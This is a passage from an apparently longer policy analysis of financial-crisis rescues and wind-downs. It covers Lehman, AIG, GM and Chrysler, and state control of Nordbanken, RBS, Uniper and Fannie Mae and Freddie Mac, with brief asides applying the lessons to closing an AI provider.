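The run on money market funds is the best evidence that Lehman's failure worsened the crisis. The run started at a fund that held Lehman's debt, as soon as Lehman stopped paying, and no other event that week explains it as well.

John Taylor, an economist at Stanford, thinks the government's confused response did more harm. In *The Financial Crisis and the Policy Responses*, Taylor (2009) measured how much banks distrusted each other by the gap between two interest rates. One is three-month Libor, the rate at which banks said they could borrow from each other for three months. The other is the average overnight rate that markets expect over the same period. A bank that lends for three months charges for the risk that the borrower fails before repaying, so the gap widens when banks think failure is more likely.

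The gap was about 0.1 percentage points before August 2007 and mostly between 0.5 and 1 for the following year. It rose a little on the day Lehman failed and dropped back on the day of AIG's rescue. It climbed steadily only after 23 September, when Paulson and Bernanke presented a two-and-a-half-page draft bill that put almost no restrictions on how the Treasury could spend the money. By mid-October the gap was about 3.5 points. Taylor thinks investors had learned that officials had no consistent policy, having rescued the investment bank Bear Stearns in March, refused to rescue Lehman and then rescued AIG.

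Share prices followed a similar pattern. The S&P 500 ended the week of Lehman's failure slightly higher than it began. A chart in Taylor's later *Causes of the Financial Crisis and the Slow Recovery* shows it falling 28% between the first announcement of the Treasury's program and the announcement of a revised version on 13 October.

This evidence has a serious weakness. Share prices fell sharply on the Monday and recovered late in the week, after news that the Treasury was preparing a huge rescue. They may have fallen again because investors began to doubt that Congress would approve it. If so, investors still feared the further failures that Lehman's collapse had led them to expect. The end of the panic is also inconclusive, because the October plan was both clearer and more generous to the banks, and either change could have calmed investors. Libor may also have been slow to show the danger,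 since banks reported their own rates and did not want to look desperate.

A third group thinks the financial system was already failing. The government had taken over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac a week before Lehman's bankruptcy, and banks had distrusted each other for more than a year. Mishkin (2010), in *Over The Cliff*, calls Lehman's failure a key trigger but considers three other events at least as important: AIG's collapse, the run on the Reserve Primary Fund, and the struggle to get the Treasury's program through Congress. Of these, only AIG's collapse clearly had separate causes. The fund's loss came from Lehman, and the Treasury designed its program in response to that week's panic.

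The three explanations are largely compatible. Mortgage losses would probably have brought down AIG and several banks that autumn even if Lehman had survived. But Lehman's failure turned those losses into a run on funds that people had thought were as safe as cash, and the government's muddled response then gave investors another reason to be afraid.

### Could the Fed have lent to Lehman?

The Federal Reserve Act let the Fed lend to non-bank firms in "unusual and exigent circumstances", if the loan was "secured to the satisfaction" of the regional Reserve Bank that made it. Fed officials took this to mean that they had to be fairly sure of repayment. Bernanke has said many times that Lehman did not have enough collateral. In 2010, he told the official inquiry into the crisis that the Fed could have saved Lehman only "by breaking the law". Paulson has also said that the government had no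 legal way to save it.

In his first explanation, on 23 September 2008, Bernanke told the Senate that the Fed and the Treasury had "declined to commit public funds" because Lehman's creditors had had time to protect themselves. Two weeks later, he said for the first time that Lehman had lacked collateral. He has since said that he regrets not being more straightforward in September.

Laurence Ball, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, examined the records of the Fed and of two investigations with subpoena power. In *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, Ball (2016) reports that, before the bankruptcy, officials hardly discussed Lehman's collateral for a loan and never discussed the legal limit. He concludes that they could have lent lawfully and that the law was not the reason for the decision not to lend.

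Ball's simplest argument compares Lehman's debts with the collateral it could have offered the Fed. With realistic prices for its doubtful assets, Lehman had about $570 billion of assets and about the same amount of debt. Of that debt, $115 billion was unsecured and not due for at least a year, so in the worst possible run Lehman would have had to repay the other $455 billion at once. Repaying its secured lenders would have released the assets pledged to them, so Lehman could have offered the Fed all $570 billion as collateral. The Fed would have lost money only if that collateral lost more than 20% of its value. Ball thinks Lehman would have needed only about $88 billion to keep going for some weeks or months. It had at least $131 billion of assets that the Fed already accepted from investment banks through an emergency lending program, the Primary Dealer Credit Facility.

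Ball's total covers the whole group, while Bernanke was talking about the parent company. The parent had only about $209 billion of assets of its own, and one subsidiary's assets do not automatically secure a loan to another. To deal with this, Lehman planned for its New York brokerage to collect assets from the rest of the group, pledge them to the Fed and pass the cash to London. The Fed prevented this by accepting only assets that the brokerage already held on Friday 12 September. It also refused to lend to Lehman's London brokerage, although a week later it agreed to lend to those of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch.

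*Let's Put the Lehman Bailout Debate to Rest*, an opinion column in Financial Advisor, calls almost all of Ball's claims wrong and questions whether Lehman was solvent. Ball puts Lehman's capital between minus $2 billion and plus $13 billion, so it may well have been insolvent. But the law at the time did not require a borrower to be solvent, and a loan could be safe for the Fed even if Lehman's other creditors later lost money.

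Ball has much the better evidence on why Lehman was not rescued. When the inquiry asked Bernanke how large the shortfall in collateral was, he did not give a figure. The New York Fed's general counsel testified that officials had never seriously considered a loan to the parent company. Ball thinks Paulson made the decision, although the law gave it to the Fed, and that he was tired of criticism for earlier rescues. Paulson had said, "I can't be Mr. Bailout." Ball also thinks officials underestimated the damage. It is less certain that a loan of $88 billion would have been enough, since it might not have persuaded customers to stay.

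### What creditors might have recovered

Lehman's bankruptcy plan of January 2011 projected that the parent company's senior unsecured creditors would recover 21.4 cents on the dollar, though they eventually received more. The FDIC estimated that they would have recovered about 97 cents if it could have used the powers Congress gave it in 2010 to take over a failing financial firm.

The FDIC's estimate started from the $210 billion of assets held by Lehman's parent company. Possible buyers had doubts about $50–70 billion of these, and the FDIC assumed losses of $40 billion on them. Shareholders and junior lenders would have absorbed the first $35 billion. The other creditors, who were owed about $175 billion, would have lost the remaining $5 billion, or about 3%.

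The result depends heavily on the assumed loss. If buyers had doubted $70 billion of assets and all of it had proved worthless, the same creditors would have lost $35 billion and recovered 80 cents on the dollar. The FDIC also assumed that nobody would claim on the parent's guarantees of its subsidiaries' debts. Its scenario begins in March 2008, after the rescue of Bear Stearns, so officials have almost six months to study Lehman's assets and find bidders before Barclays buys it. *Bankruptcy Not Bailout* (2012) says the FDIC made many overoptimistic assumptions. The FDIC was also describing how well it would have used its own new powers. Still, even 80 cents would have been far more than the bankruptcy plan projected, and most of the improvement would have come from selling a working business before its staff and customers left.

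### How AIG ran out of cash

AIG had $1.06 trillion of assets at the end of 2007, and most of its business was ordinary insurance. It got into trouble through two bets on American property. McDonald and Paulson (2015), in *AIG in Hindsight*, estimate that the two had together lost about $50 billion by the day of the rescue. (This is Anna Paulson, a Federal Reserve economist, and not the Treasury Secretary.)

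The first bet was in securities lending. AIG's life insurers owned many corporate bonds, which AIG lent to banks, usually for a month, in return for cash. It had to repay the cash when a bank returned the bonds, but instead of keeping the money somewhere safe, it put much of it into mortgage securities. Suppose AIG received $100 million and bought mortgage securities that it could later sell for only $60 million. When the bank returned the bonds, AIG would have to find $40 million elsewhere. By 2008 each bank had good reason to ask for its money before the others did. Banks wanted $5.2 billion back on 15 September alone, and $24 billion between 12 and 30 September.

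The second bet was in credit default swaps, which AIG had sold on $527 billion of debt. Most of the trouble came from swaps on $78 billion of collateralized debt obligations, securities backed by pools of other debts, in this case often risky mortgages. Under most of the contracts, AIG had to hand over collateral once the insured security had fallen far enough in price, even if nobody had missed a payment.

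For example, AIG might have insured a $1 billion security and agreed to provide collateral for any fall in price beyond 8%. If the price fell by 30%, AIG would owe $220 million of collateral. If the 8% allowance applied only while AIG had a high credit rating, a downgrade would immediately increase the collateral owed to $300 million. When the rating agencies downgraded AIG on 15 September, its counterparties' total demands rose by $8.6 billion to $32 billion. AIG had provided $19.6 billion and could not raise the rest.

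AIG's executives said the mortgage investments were "money good", meaning that they would eventually pay in full. If so, AIG was only short of cash. McDonald and Paulson followed the securities until October 2014. By then, the securities that AIG had bought with the banks' cash had lost about 5% of their original value, and those it had insured had lost about 12%. The executives were wrong to expect no losses, but panic had also pushed prices well below what the securities would later pay. In late 2008, buyers would pay only about half of face value.

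### The rescue and its cost

The Fed agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion, and the Treasury got a 79.9% stake in return. This time the Fed accepted shares in AIG's insurance subsidiaries as collateral. Ball points out that their value was highly uncertain and might have been less than the loan, so he thinks the Fed took more risk with AIG than it would have by lending to Lehman.

The loan was not enough, so the government changed the terms in November 2008 and again in March 2009. The help available to AIG eventually reached $182.3 billion. At least $58 billion of it dealt with the losses from securities lending, including $19 billion of new capital for AIG's life insurers. Without that capital, eight of the 11 largest life insurers that had taken part in the lending would have been insolvent by the regulators' measure.

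When the Treasury sold its last AIG shares in December 2012, it said that the government had made $22.7 billion overall. A profit does not show that the rescue was a good investment when officials made it. For example, an investment with an 80% chance of gaining $22.7 billion and a 20% chance of losing $100 billion would usually make a profit, but it would lose $1.8 billion on average.

### Paying the banks in full

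The swaps kept costing AIG money after the rescue because the insured securities kept falling in price. AIG soon drew about $61 billion of the loan. According to a staff report for the House Oversight Committee (2012), the New York Fed thought that another downgrade would probably bankrupt the company. In November the New York Fed set up a company, Maiden Lane III, to buy the insured securities from the banks, which then cancelled the swaps.

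Maiden Lane III paid the banks $26.8 billion, the estimated market price of the securities. The banks also kept about $35 billion of collateral that AIG had already given them, so in total they received the full face value, about $62 billion.

The New York Fed did ask for a discount. Neil Barofsky, the special inspector general, told the House Oversight Committee that Fed staff telephoned eight of the largest counterparties over two days. The Swiss bank UBS offered 2% if the others did the same, but the other banks and the French banking regulator refused, according to Insurance Times' *More than $27bn simply handed over to the banks*. Barofsky wrote in his 2009 report that this approach "offered little opportunity for success" and that the Fed's help had "effectively transferred tens of billions of dollars of cash" to the counterparties, as quoted in Calculated Risk's *TARP Watchdog* (2009).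 He thought the Fed should have pressed the American banks harder, since it supervised them and many had already received public money.

The New York Fed replied that it would have been wrong to use its supervisory powers to win concessions, especially if foreign banks ended up with better terms, according to *Sigtarp report criticises New York Fed*. It also said it had little bargaining power because the government had already committed to saving AIG. Congress's auditors later found that the New York Fed had stopped asking for concessions before some of the banks answered, according to Insurance Journal's *GAO Report Raises Questions About New York Fed in 2008 AIG Bailout* (2011).

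The New York Fed was right that by November it could no longer credibly threaten to let AIG fail, but it had lost that threat by rescuing AIG in September without asking the banks for anything in return. The discount it came closest to getting, UBS's 2%, would have saved only about $1.2 billion if applied to every bank.

McDonald and Paulson think that critics exaggerate the banks' gain by describing the whole $62 billion as a gift. About $18.5 billion was collateral that the banks had received before the rescue and would have kept if AIG had gone bankrupt. Another $26.8 billion bought securities that the government later sold at a profit. The rescue clearly gave the banks $17.7 billion of further collateral on AIG's swaps. They probably gained somewhat more, because few other buyers would have paid that much for the securities in November 2008.

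### Could officials have honoured the contracts and let AIG fail?

Officials rescued AIG because so many other firms were connected to it. McDonald and Paulson estimated how much AIG's six most exposed swap counterparties would have lost immediately if it had gone bankrupt on 16 September. They compared the collateral the counterparties had requested with what AIG had provided.

| Bank | Collateral AIG still owed | Share of the bank's capital | Assets it would have to sell to restore its ratio of capital to assets |
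|---|---|---|---|
| Société Générale | $4.2 billion | 7.6% | $128 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | $2.5 billion | 5.4% | $59 billion |
| Merrill Lynch | $1.0 billion | 2.7% | $24 billion |
| UBS | $1.0 billion | 2.4% | $43 billion |
| DZ Bank | $0.7 billion | 7.0% | $47 billion |
| Rabobank | $0.6 billion | 1.3% | $12 billion |

None of the six banks would have lost as much as a tenth of its capital. As with Continental's correspondent banks, the direct losses look bearable. The danger was that the banks might then sell assets to restore their ratio of capital to assets. A bank with $1,000 billion of assets and $50 billion of capital that loses $2.5 billion has to sell about $50 billion of assets to return to its original ratio. Together, the six would have had to sell about $312 billion in a market with few buyers. They would also have lost their insurance on securities that were still falling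 in value, so their losses would have grown.

AIG was connected to other firms through its commercial paper as well as its swaps. It had issued about $20 billion of this paper, compared with $5.7 billion for Lehman, and money market funds were already facing a run because of Lehman's paper. This was probably the strongest reason to rescue AIG that Tuesday. The case for protecting the banks that had lent against AIG's bonds was weaker because most could have kept the bonds, although the law was unclear in some of the states where AIG's insurers were based.

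To let AIG fail and still protect these creditors, the government would have had to pay the swap counterparties and commercial paper holders itself, while state regulators took over the insurers. It had no good way to do this on 16 September. Bankruptcy would have let the banks cancel their swaps immediately. The Fed could only make secured loans, and Congress did not give the Treasury money for rescues until October. No official had the power to move AIG's contracts into a new company, as the FDIC could with a failed bank's deposits.

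In November the government used Maiden Lane III to end AIG's most dangerous swaps without relying on AIG to keep paying. Officials could therefore separate at least this part of the business once they had two months and a source of money. They could then have considered closing the rest of AIG in steps, but this would have been slow because AIG had more than 200 companies in over 130 countries, according to GAO's *Status of Government Assistance Provided to AIG*.

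Fear of contagion is a reason to protect creditors but not owners, so it does not explain why AIG's shareholders kept a fifth of the company. A member of the panel that oversaw the rescue program for the U.S. Congress said that under the normal rules, the shareholders should have lost everything and creditors should have taken substantial losses.

### The lesson officials drew

Officials concluded that they should never again have to choose between an uncontrolled bankruptcy and an open-ended rescue. *Lehman and "Orderly Liquidation"* (2012) says there is "little doubt" that large financial firms need a third option, and Congress created one in 2010. But *Lehman Brothers bankruptcy, what lessons can be drawn?* describes the debate over the week's lessons as largely unsettled and notes that the 2010 law still makes ordinary bankruptcy the normal route.

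One failure should change an official's estimate of the danger, but only by a limited amount. If an official believed that one in ten failures of this kind would start a crisis, about as firmly as if they had watched ten such failures, Lehman would raise the count to two in 11, or 18%. If the official thought there was only a 50% chance that Lehman caused the panic, the estimate would rise to about 14%. Either figure could justify a rescue under the rescue test without implying that every such failure causes a crisis.

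Lehman also failed in an unusually bad way. Its failure came six months after the rescue of Bear Stearns, which had encouraged creditors to expect help, and it happened over a weekend with no public money to keep essential operations going except at the New York brokerage. On 14 September Lehman's executives began planning a six-month wind-down, but they gave up when they learned that the Fed would not finance it. The panic is therefore good evidence against stopping a large financial firm suddenly and without preparation, but much weaker evidence that the firm has to survive. It also provides little evidence about closing an AI provider whose customers mainly need their work done, because the worst damage from Lehman came from lenders and investors trying to get their money out.

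The lesson of Lehman depends on whether the Fed had the legal authority to save it. If Bernanke is right that officials wanted to save the firm but could not, Lehman is a rare exception to their usual practice of letting firms fail only when they think it is safe. If Ball is right that they could have saved it but underestimated the damage from its failure, their judgement about which firms can safely fail deserves less trust than it usually gets.

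## The General Motors and Chrysler bankruptcies

Lehman went bankrupt with no plan and little public money behind it. Nine months later the US government deliberately sent General Motors (GM) and Chrysler through bankruptcy, with tens of billions of dollars to keep their factories open. People who favour rescues and people who favour wind-downs can both cite the case, because public money kept the carmakers running while the old companies closed and their shareholders lost everything. The government rescued the businesses but treated their owners and many of their creditors more like those of a firm being wound down.

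GM employed about 240,000 people, paid pensions to another 500,000 and bought parts from more than 11,000 suppliers, according to *In re Motors Liquidation Co* (2016), a ruling on the bankruptcy by the Second Circuit appeals court. The company had lost more than $70 billion in a year and a half.

### From the Senate's refusal to the bankruptcy court

In October 2008 GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, asked Paulson for $10 billion in loans and credit. According to the U.S. Treasury's *TARP Tracker from October 2008 to December 2020* (2020), he feared that creditors and suppliers would run on the company like depositors on a bank. The White House replied in November that the bank rescue fund, TARP, was for financial institutions. On 10 December the House passed a separate bill to lend the carmakers $14 billion. The bill failed in the Senate the next day, after talks broke down over a proposal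 for deeper cuts to union members' pay and benefits.

Eight days later President Bush lent them TARP money anyway, $13.4 billion to GM and $4 billion to Chrysler. *Resolution and Restructuring*, a case study of Chrysler, notes that some observers doubted Congress had meant the fund for carmakers.

Each company had to produce a plan to become profitable, and the government could demand its money back if the plan was not good enough. On 30 March 2009 President Obama rejected both plans. He gave Chrysler 30 days to agree a partnership with the Italian carmaker Fiat, and GM 60 days to plan bigger cuts. Chrysler filed for bankruptcy on 30 April and GM on 1 June. Each sold its main business to a new company within about six weeks of filing.

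### How the sale left old debts behind

In an ordinary reorganization, creditors vote on the firm's plan, and the process can take years. GM and Chrysler instead used section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets a bankrupt firm sell its assets with a judge's approval. Creditors may object to the sale, but they don't vote on it. The judge can make the sale "free and clear", so that people with claims on the old company can't pursue the buyer.

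Suppose a carmaker's business is worth $40 billion and it owes $100 billion. A new company buys the business and agrees to take on $30 billion of the old debts, such as warranties and suppliers' bills, because it needs customers and parts. It pays for the rest of the business with $10 billion of its own shares. The creditors whose debts it takes on receive everything they are owed. The other creditors are owed $70 billion and share the $10 billion, so they receive about 14 cents on the dollar. If all the creditors had shared equally, each would have received 40 cents on the dollar.

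The old GM became Motors Liquidation Company. It kept $1.175 billion in cash, some unwanted property and most of the old debts, along with a tenth of the new GM's shares to pass on to creditors. The new GM took on 15 kinds of liability, including warranty repairs and accidents that happened after the sale. The judge heard more than 850 objections in three days and approved the sale on 5 July 2009.

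In the Marlow example, a competitor bought the payroll business. No competitor offered to buy GM, so the Treasury itself financed the buyer and received 60.8% of the buyer's shares.

### Who lost and who was protected

| Group | GM | Chrysler |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Lost everything | Lost everything |
| Top managers | Government removed Wagoner and picked a new board | Fiat's chief executive took over |
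| Secured lenders | Repaid in full | $2 billion for $6.9 billion of loans |
| Bondholders | 10% of the new company, and warrants for another 15%, for $27.1 billion of bonds | No comparable public bonds |
| Retirees' health trust | $9 billion in debt and preferred stock, and 17.5% of the new company, for $20 billion | $4.6 billion note and 55% of the new company, for about $10 billion |
| Dealers | Well over 1,000 lost their contracts | 789 lost their contracts |

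GM's April plan alone would have cut 21,000 more jobs, but union members who stayed mostly kept their base pay. The government also treated some retirees of Delphi, a parts maker that GM had once owned, better than others. GM topped up the pensions of many union retirees but not those of salaried ones, and Congress held hearings about this for years.

The new GM went public in November 2010 at $33 a share, which valued the company at about $50 billion. At that price, the health trust had received about 88 cents per dollar owed. Bondholders had received 18 cents in shares, plus warrants (rights to buy more shares at a fixed price) that may have been worth about another 18 cents. Neither group had any collateral, so in an ordinary bankruptcy they would have expected similar treatment.

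The commercial argument for this difference is that the new company needed its workers, who cared about their retirement benefits, but no longer needed the old bondholders. A private buyer might have made a similar choice, though perhaps a less generous one. But this buyer was a government that depended on union members' votes, so it also had a political reason to favour the workers.

### The dispute over Chrysler's secured lenders

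Chrysler's secured lenders had a stronger complaint, because their loans were backed by almost everything the company owned. Bankruptcy law normally entitles secured lenders to the value of their collateral before unsecured creditors get anything. The lenders received 29 cents on the dollar. The health trust had no collateral, yet its note alone was worth about 46 cents on the dollar if the new Chrysler repaid it.

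Lenders who held most of the debt accepted the offer. Several of the largest were banks that had taken TARP money, so critics doubted that they had chosen freely. Three Indiana state funds, two of them pension funds, went to court to stop the sale. They lost in the bankruptcy court and on appeal, and the Supreme Court let the sale proceed after delaying it for only a day.

The government answered that the lenders were entitled to what their collateral would fetch, not the full amount of their loans. If a lender is owed $100 and the factory behind the loan would sell for $20, the lender's priority covers only $20. Chrysler's adviser thought a liquidation would raise less than $2 billion for the lenders. On this view, they lost nothing by the sale, and the trust got its shares from the new company and its government backers.

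*The Chrysler and General Motors bankruptcies* concludes that the government's intervention distorted the bankruptcy process. Critics of the intervention have a good point about the price. An open auction would have been the best way to find out what Chrysler was worth, but the sale rules favoured bidders who accepted the deal with the union, and nobody bid against Fiat and the Treasury. The lenders probably got at least as much as a liquidation would have paid them in the spring of 2009, but the sale did not prove it.

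### Could private lenders have paid for it?

A bankrupt firm needs cash to pay wages and buy parts while the court deals with its debts. It usually borrows the money from private lenders, who agree because the court lets them be repaid before earlier creditors. The government lent GM about $30 billion for this purpose.

Defenders of the rescue say no private lender could have provided nearly that much. Ford had mortgaged its assets to borrow $23.5 billion while credit was still available, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors*. By the time GM needed money, the credit markets had frozen. The judge who approved the sale wrote that the only alternative was liquidation.

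Critics reply that ordinary bankruptcy might have saved the companies, perhaps with less intrusive help from the government. Mitt Romney, for example, suggested in November 2008 that the government guarantee private loans to the carmakers in bankruptcy. The Treasury would have taken the risk without choosing the owners or deciding which creditors to favour. This seems the best version of the reply, but critics who make it accept that the companies needed public support. Romney's plan would also have been slower, and GM was losing more than $10 billion a quarter.

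Events weakened one argument against bankruptcy. Wagoner had said in November 2008, "You can't sell cars to people under those circumstances," but GM kept selling cars throughout its bankruptcy, helped by a government guarantee of its warranties. Customers could evidently tolerate a short bankruptcy if someone they trusted guaranteed the product.

### What the rescue cost and what it saved

The Treasury put $50.2 billion into GM and lost $10.5 billion of it. It lost about $1.2 billion on Chrysler, according to ProPublica's *Companies*. It spent $79.7 billion on the whole industry, including auto lenders, and got back $70.6 billion, a loss of $9.1 billion.

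These figures leave out a large tax benefit. A company that changes hands in bankruptcy normally loses the right to set its old losses against future profits. Because the buyer was the Treasury, the new GM kept $45 billion of losses and other deductions, which could have saved it almost $16 billion at the 35% tax rate of the time. The Treasury recovered some of this through a higher price for its GM shares, but the tax benefit is still a good example of what Block calls a covert bailout.

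The best-known estimates of the benefit came from the Center for Automotive Research, a Michigan institute with close ties to the industry. It estimated that the rescue saved about 1.1 million jobs in 2009 and another 314,000 in 2010, most of them outside GM and Chrysler. These figures compare what happened with a worst case in which the two companies shut down, their suppliers failed, and other carmakers had to stop production for lack of parts.

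That chain of events was plausible because carmakers shared many suppliers, which is partly why Ford supported help for its competitors. But the government was already offering suppliers up to $5 billion of protection against unpaid bills, and it could have expanded that program if it had let one carmaker close. The estimate is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a best guess.

According to a forecast cited by the Center for Automotive Research (2010), avoiding the worst case would save the government $32.3 billion over two years in benefits and lost taxes. By the rescue test, a rescue that costs $9.1 billion pays for itself if the chance of the worst case is above 28%. But in September 2009 the Congressional Budget Office expected the government to lose $40 billion, as the Congressional Oversight Panel (2011) reports. At that cost, the rescue would not have paid for itself even if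 the worst case had been certain. To justify a loss that large, officials also needed to count the harm to workers. In the same forecast, avoiding the worst case would save $81.8 billion in personal income, which lowers the threshold for a $40 billion loss to 49%.

In 2015, the economists Austan Goolsbee and Alan Krueger judged the rescue a success, although they were partly assessing their own work, having taken part in the decision as members of the Obama administration. The administration had been divided over Chrysler. Goolsbee had doubts in 2009 because many Chrysler customers would have bought from GM or Ford instead. If six in ten had switched to other American-made cars, closing Chrysler would have destroyed only about 40% as much work as its sales suggested. This argument was much weaker for GM, which was too big for its rivals to replace quickly.

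The Economic Policy Institute's *By Saving Billions in Retiree Health and Pension Benefits* argues that the rescue was an even bigger success than people acknowledged. The retirees gained, but part of their gain came from bondholders and taxpayers, so not all of it should count as a benefit to the country.

### The ignition switch

While officials were repairing GM's finances, millions of its cars had a dangerous defect. The ignition switch turned too easily, so a heavy keychain or a knock from the driver's knee could shut off the engine while the car was moving. The driver would then lose power steering and power brakes, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash.

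GM's engineers knew before production began in 2002 that the switch did not meet the company's own specifications. One called it "the switch from hell." GM classed the resulting stalls as a customer satisfaction issue, not a safety issue. In 2005 it rejected a change to the key that would have greatly reduced the problem for less than a dollar a car. An engineer's redesign in 2006 strengthened the switch in new cars, but GM kept the same part number, which made the change hard to detect. By May 2009, weeks before the bankruptcy, GM's staff had identified the switch as one of the two most likely causes of the airbag failures.

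The new GM inherited the defect and many of the people who knew about it. Prosecutors found that its staff had clearly linked the switch to the airbag failures by spring 2012. The law required GM to report a safety defect within five days, but it waited about 20 months, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). For about a year of that time, its dealers sold used cars that had the switch but were certified as having an ignition that met all safety standards. The recall began in February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last GM shares.

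GM first counted 13 deaths from the switch. A compensation fund financed by GM later accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries and offered $594.5 million, according to the fund's final report, reprinted by Autoblog (2015). The fund did not require engineering proof that the switch had caused a crash, and it ignored speeding, drinking and unworn seat belts, so the switch may not have caused all 124 deaths. Of the 399 accepted claims, 271 came from accidents on or after the day the sale closed. A recall in the summer of 2009 might have prevented some of those accidents.

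In September 2015 GM agreed to forfeit $900 million and accept an independent monitor, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the company kept to the terms. Prosecutors did not charge any employees. The same day, GM announced a $575 million settlement of most of the civil lawsuits, according to the Juneau Empire's *GM will pay $900M over deadly ignition switch scandal*.

The sale order at first protected the new GM from many other claims. The company had agreed to pay for accidents after the sale, but not for earlier ones or for the lost value of older cars, which lawyers put at $7–10 billion. In April 2015 the bankruptcy judge found that the old GM should have written to the car owners about the sale, since it knew or should have known about the defect. He still blocked most of their claims, because he thought he would have approved the same sale even if they had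 objected.

The Second Circuit reversed this in July 2016. It noted that state attorneys general had won protection for buyers of faulty cars during the 2009 hearings without any legal right to it. The owners might have done the same, since the government wanted a quick sale and needed people to trust GM's cars. GM could not use the order against people it had denied the chance to bargain. The ruling restored their right to sue, but it came seven years after the sale, and in 2020 GM settled the claims over lost value for only about $120 million.

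The government's team had examined GM's debts, labour costs, brands, dealers and managers, which, unlike the ignition switch, had made the company insolvent. GM also had little immediate reason to disclose the defect during the bankruptcy. Disclosure would have brought investigations and lawsuits that could have delayed the sale, while the penalty for silence was distant and uncertain. The appeal court did not decide whether anyone had kept quiet for that reason.

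Officials could have required GM to list every safety problem it was investigating as a condition of the loans. That might not have been enough, because the federal car safety regulator had been asking about the stalls since 2004 or 2005 without learning the truth. Officials would have needed access to the engineers' files and someone able to understand them. A government that financed the sale of an AI provider would need to see the provider's incident records and unpublished safety tests before the models went to a new owner, while it could still refuse to pay.

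## State control of failing firms in the West and in China

The US government sold its last shares in GM about four and a half years after the carmaker's bankruptcy, and its last shares in AIG a little over four years after rescuing the company. It took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the same month that it rescued AIG, and it still runs them as of late 2026.

State control can make a failing firm easier to close, because officials can inspect its accounts, dismiss its managers and split it up without the owners' consent. But it can also commit the state to the firm, because creditors start to treat the firm's debts as the government's, and anyone who would lose from a closure can now blame a minister. The Western cases suggest that the outcome depends heavily on whether officials decide early which parts to keep.

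### Nordbanken, 1992

Swedish banks lent heavily against commercial property in the late 1980s, and prices collapsed soon afterwards. The state already owned most of Nordbanken, one of the largest banks. In 1992 the state bought out the private shareholders for about 2 billion kronor, which looks generous because the bank soon needed another 10 billion kronor of capital. In September that year the government guaranteed full payment to the creditors of every Swedish bank, but gave shareholders no such guarantee.

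The government then split Nordbanken in two. A new state company, Securum, paid about 50 billion kronor for loans with a face value of 67 billion. The state gave Securum 24 billion kronor of capital so that it could absorb losses. Suppose a developer owed 100 million kronor and the building securing the loan would sell for 55 million. A bank with little capital would be tempted to extend the loan and hope for better prices. Securum would have paid about 75 million for such a loan and held about 36 million of capital against it, so it could sell the building and take the 20 million loss.

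Officials expected Securum to need 10 to 15 years, but it finished in 1997, after five, partly because the property market recovered. It returned about 14 billion kronor to the state. The state held shares in the healthy bank, Nordbanken, for much longer. It began selling them in 1995 and sold the last in 2013, by which time Nordbanken had become part of Nordea. Estimates of the cost of the whole Swedish bank rescue range from about 2% of a year's GDP to almost nothing, depending largely on the end date used.

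### Royal Bank of Scotland, 2008–2025

Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) had about £2.4 trillion of assets at the end of 2008, more than the British economy produced in a year. It had helped buy the Dutch bank ABN AMRO a year earlier with little capital to spare, and by October 2008 it was within hours of running out of cash. The government put in £45.5 billion over the next 14 months and ended up owning about 84% of the bank. The old shareholders kept the rest, but their shares had lost more than 90% of their value. Depositors and ordinary lenders lost nothing.

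Unlike Sweden, Britain did not split its failing bank early. It considered breaking up RBS in 2013 but rejected the idea, and the bank instead set up an internal unit for £38 billion of its worst assets. RBS reported a loss every year from 2008 to 2016. It closed or sold most of its foreign and investment banking, and by the end of 2017 it had less than a third of its 2008 assets. State control therefore allowed much of the firm to be wound down, but slowly.

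Selling the shares was awkward because the government had paid an average of 502 pence each. In August 2015 it sold the first batch at 330 pence, raising £2.1 billion for shares that had cost about £3.2 billion. The purchase money was already spent, so the decision to sell should have depended on whether the shares would do better than 330 pence if the government waited. But opposition politicians could describe any sale below the purchase price as a loss to taxpayers, and the next sale did not come until 2018. The government sold its last shares in the bank, by then called NatWest, in May 2025. It had recovered about £35 billion, roughly £10 billion less than it had spent, not counting interest on the money it had borrowed.

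### Uniper, 2022

Uniper, Germany's largest gas importer, needed rescuing because of a foreign government's decision. It had agreed to supply local utilities and manufacturers at prices set in advance, and it bought much of the gas from Russia's Gazprom. When Gazprom cut deliveries in the summer of 2022, Uniper had to buy replacements at the market price. A company that has promised gas at €20 per megawatt-hour but must buy it at €200 loses €180 million on every million megawatt-hours. At worst, Uniper lost more than €100 million a day.

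If Uniper had stopped deliveries, its customers would have had to find gas in the same market, and some local utilities would probably have failed too. The contagion would have spread through supply contracts, and officials could estimate it more easily than contagion from a bank because they could see who was buying the gas. In July the government agreed to take 30% of the company. Gazprom's deliveries fell further, and by September the government had decided to take about 99%.

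The German state eventually put €13.5 billion of capital into Uniper, though the European Commission had approved up to €34.5 billion. Uniper's main owner, the Finnish energy company Fortum, sold its shares to the German government for about €500 million after spending roughly €7 billion on them. Customers kept their contracts. Gas prices then fell, Uniper returned to profit in 2023, and in March 2025 it paid the government about €2.6 billion.

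The Commission approved the aid to Uniper on the condition that Germany reduce its stake to no more than 25% plus one share by the end of 2028. Such deadlines can slip. RBS, which the Commission told to sell about 300 branches, tried and failed for years, then paid for a package of roughly £800 million to help its competitors instead. Still, Germany needs the Commission's permission to postpone the sale of Uniper, whereas American officials can keep Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac under government control without seeking anyone's approval.

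### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac since 2008

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, package them into securities and guarantee the payments to investors. Before 2008 they were private companies chartered by Congress. By law, the government did not back their debts, but investors widely believed that it did. When the housing market collapsed, they had guaranteed $3.7 trillion of mortgage securities and owed another $1.2 trillion on their own bonds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in Conservatorship* (2020).

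FHFA described the conservatorship as a way of "returning the entities to normal business operations". Paulson called the next few months a "time out" in the debate over the companies' future, as ProgramBusiness' *Paulson Says Next Months Are a "Time Out" for Mortgage Giants* (2008) reported. The next president and Congress were supposed to settle the debate.

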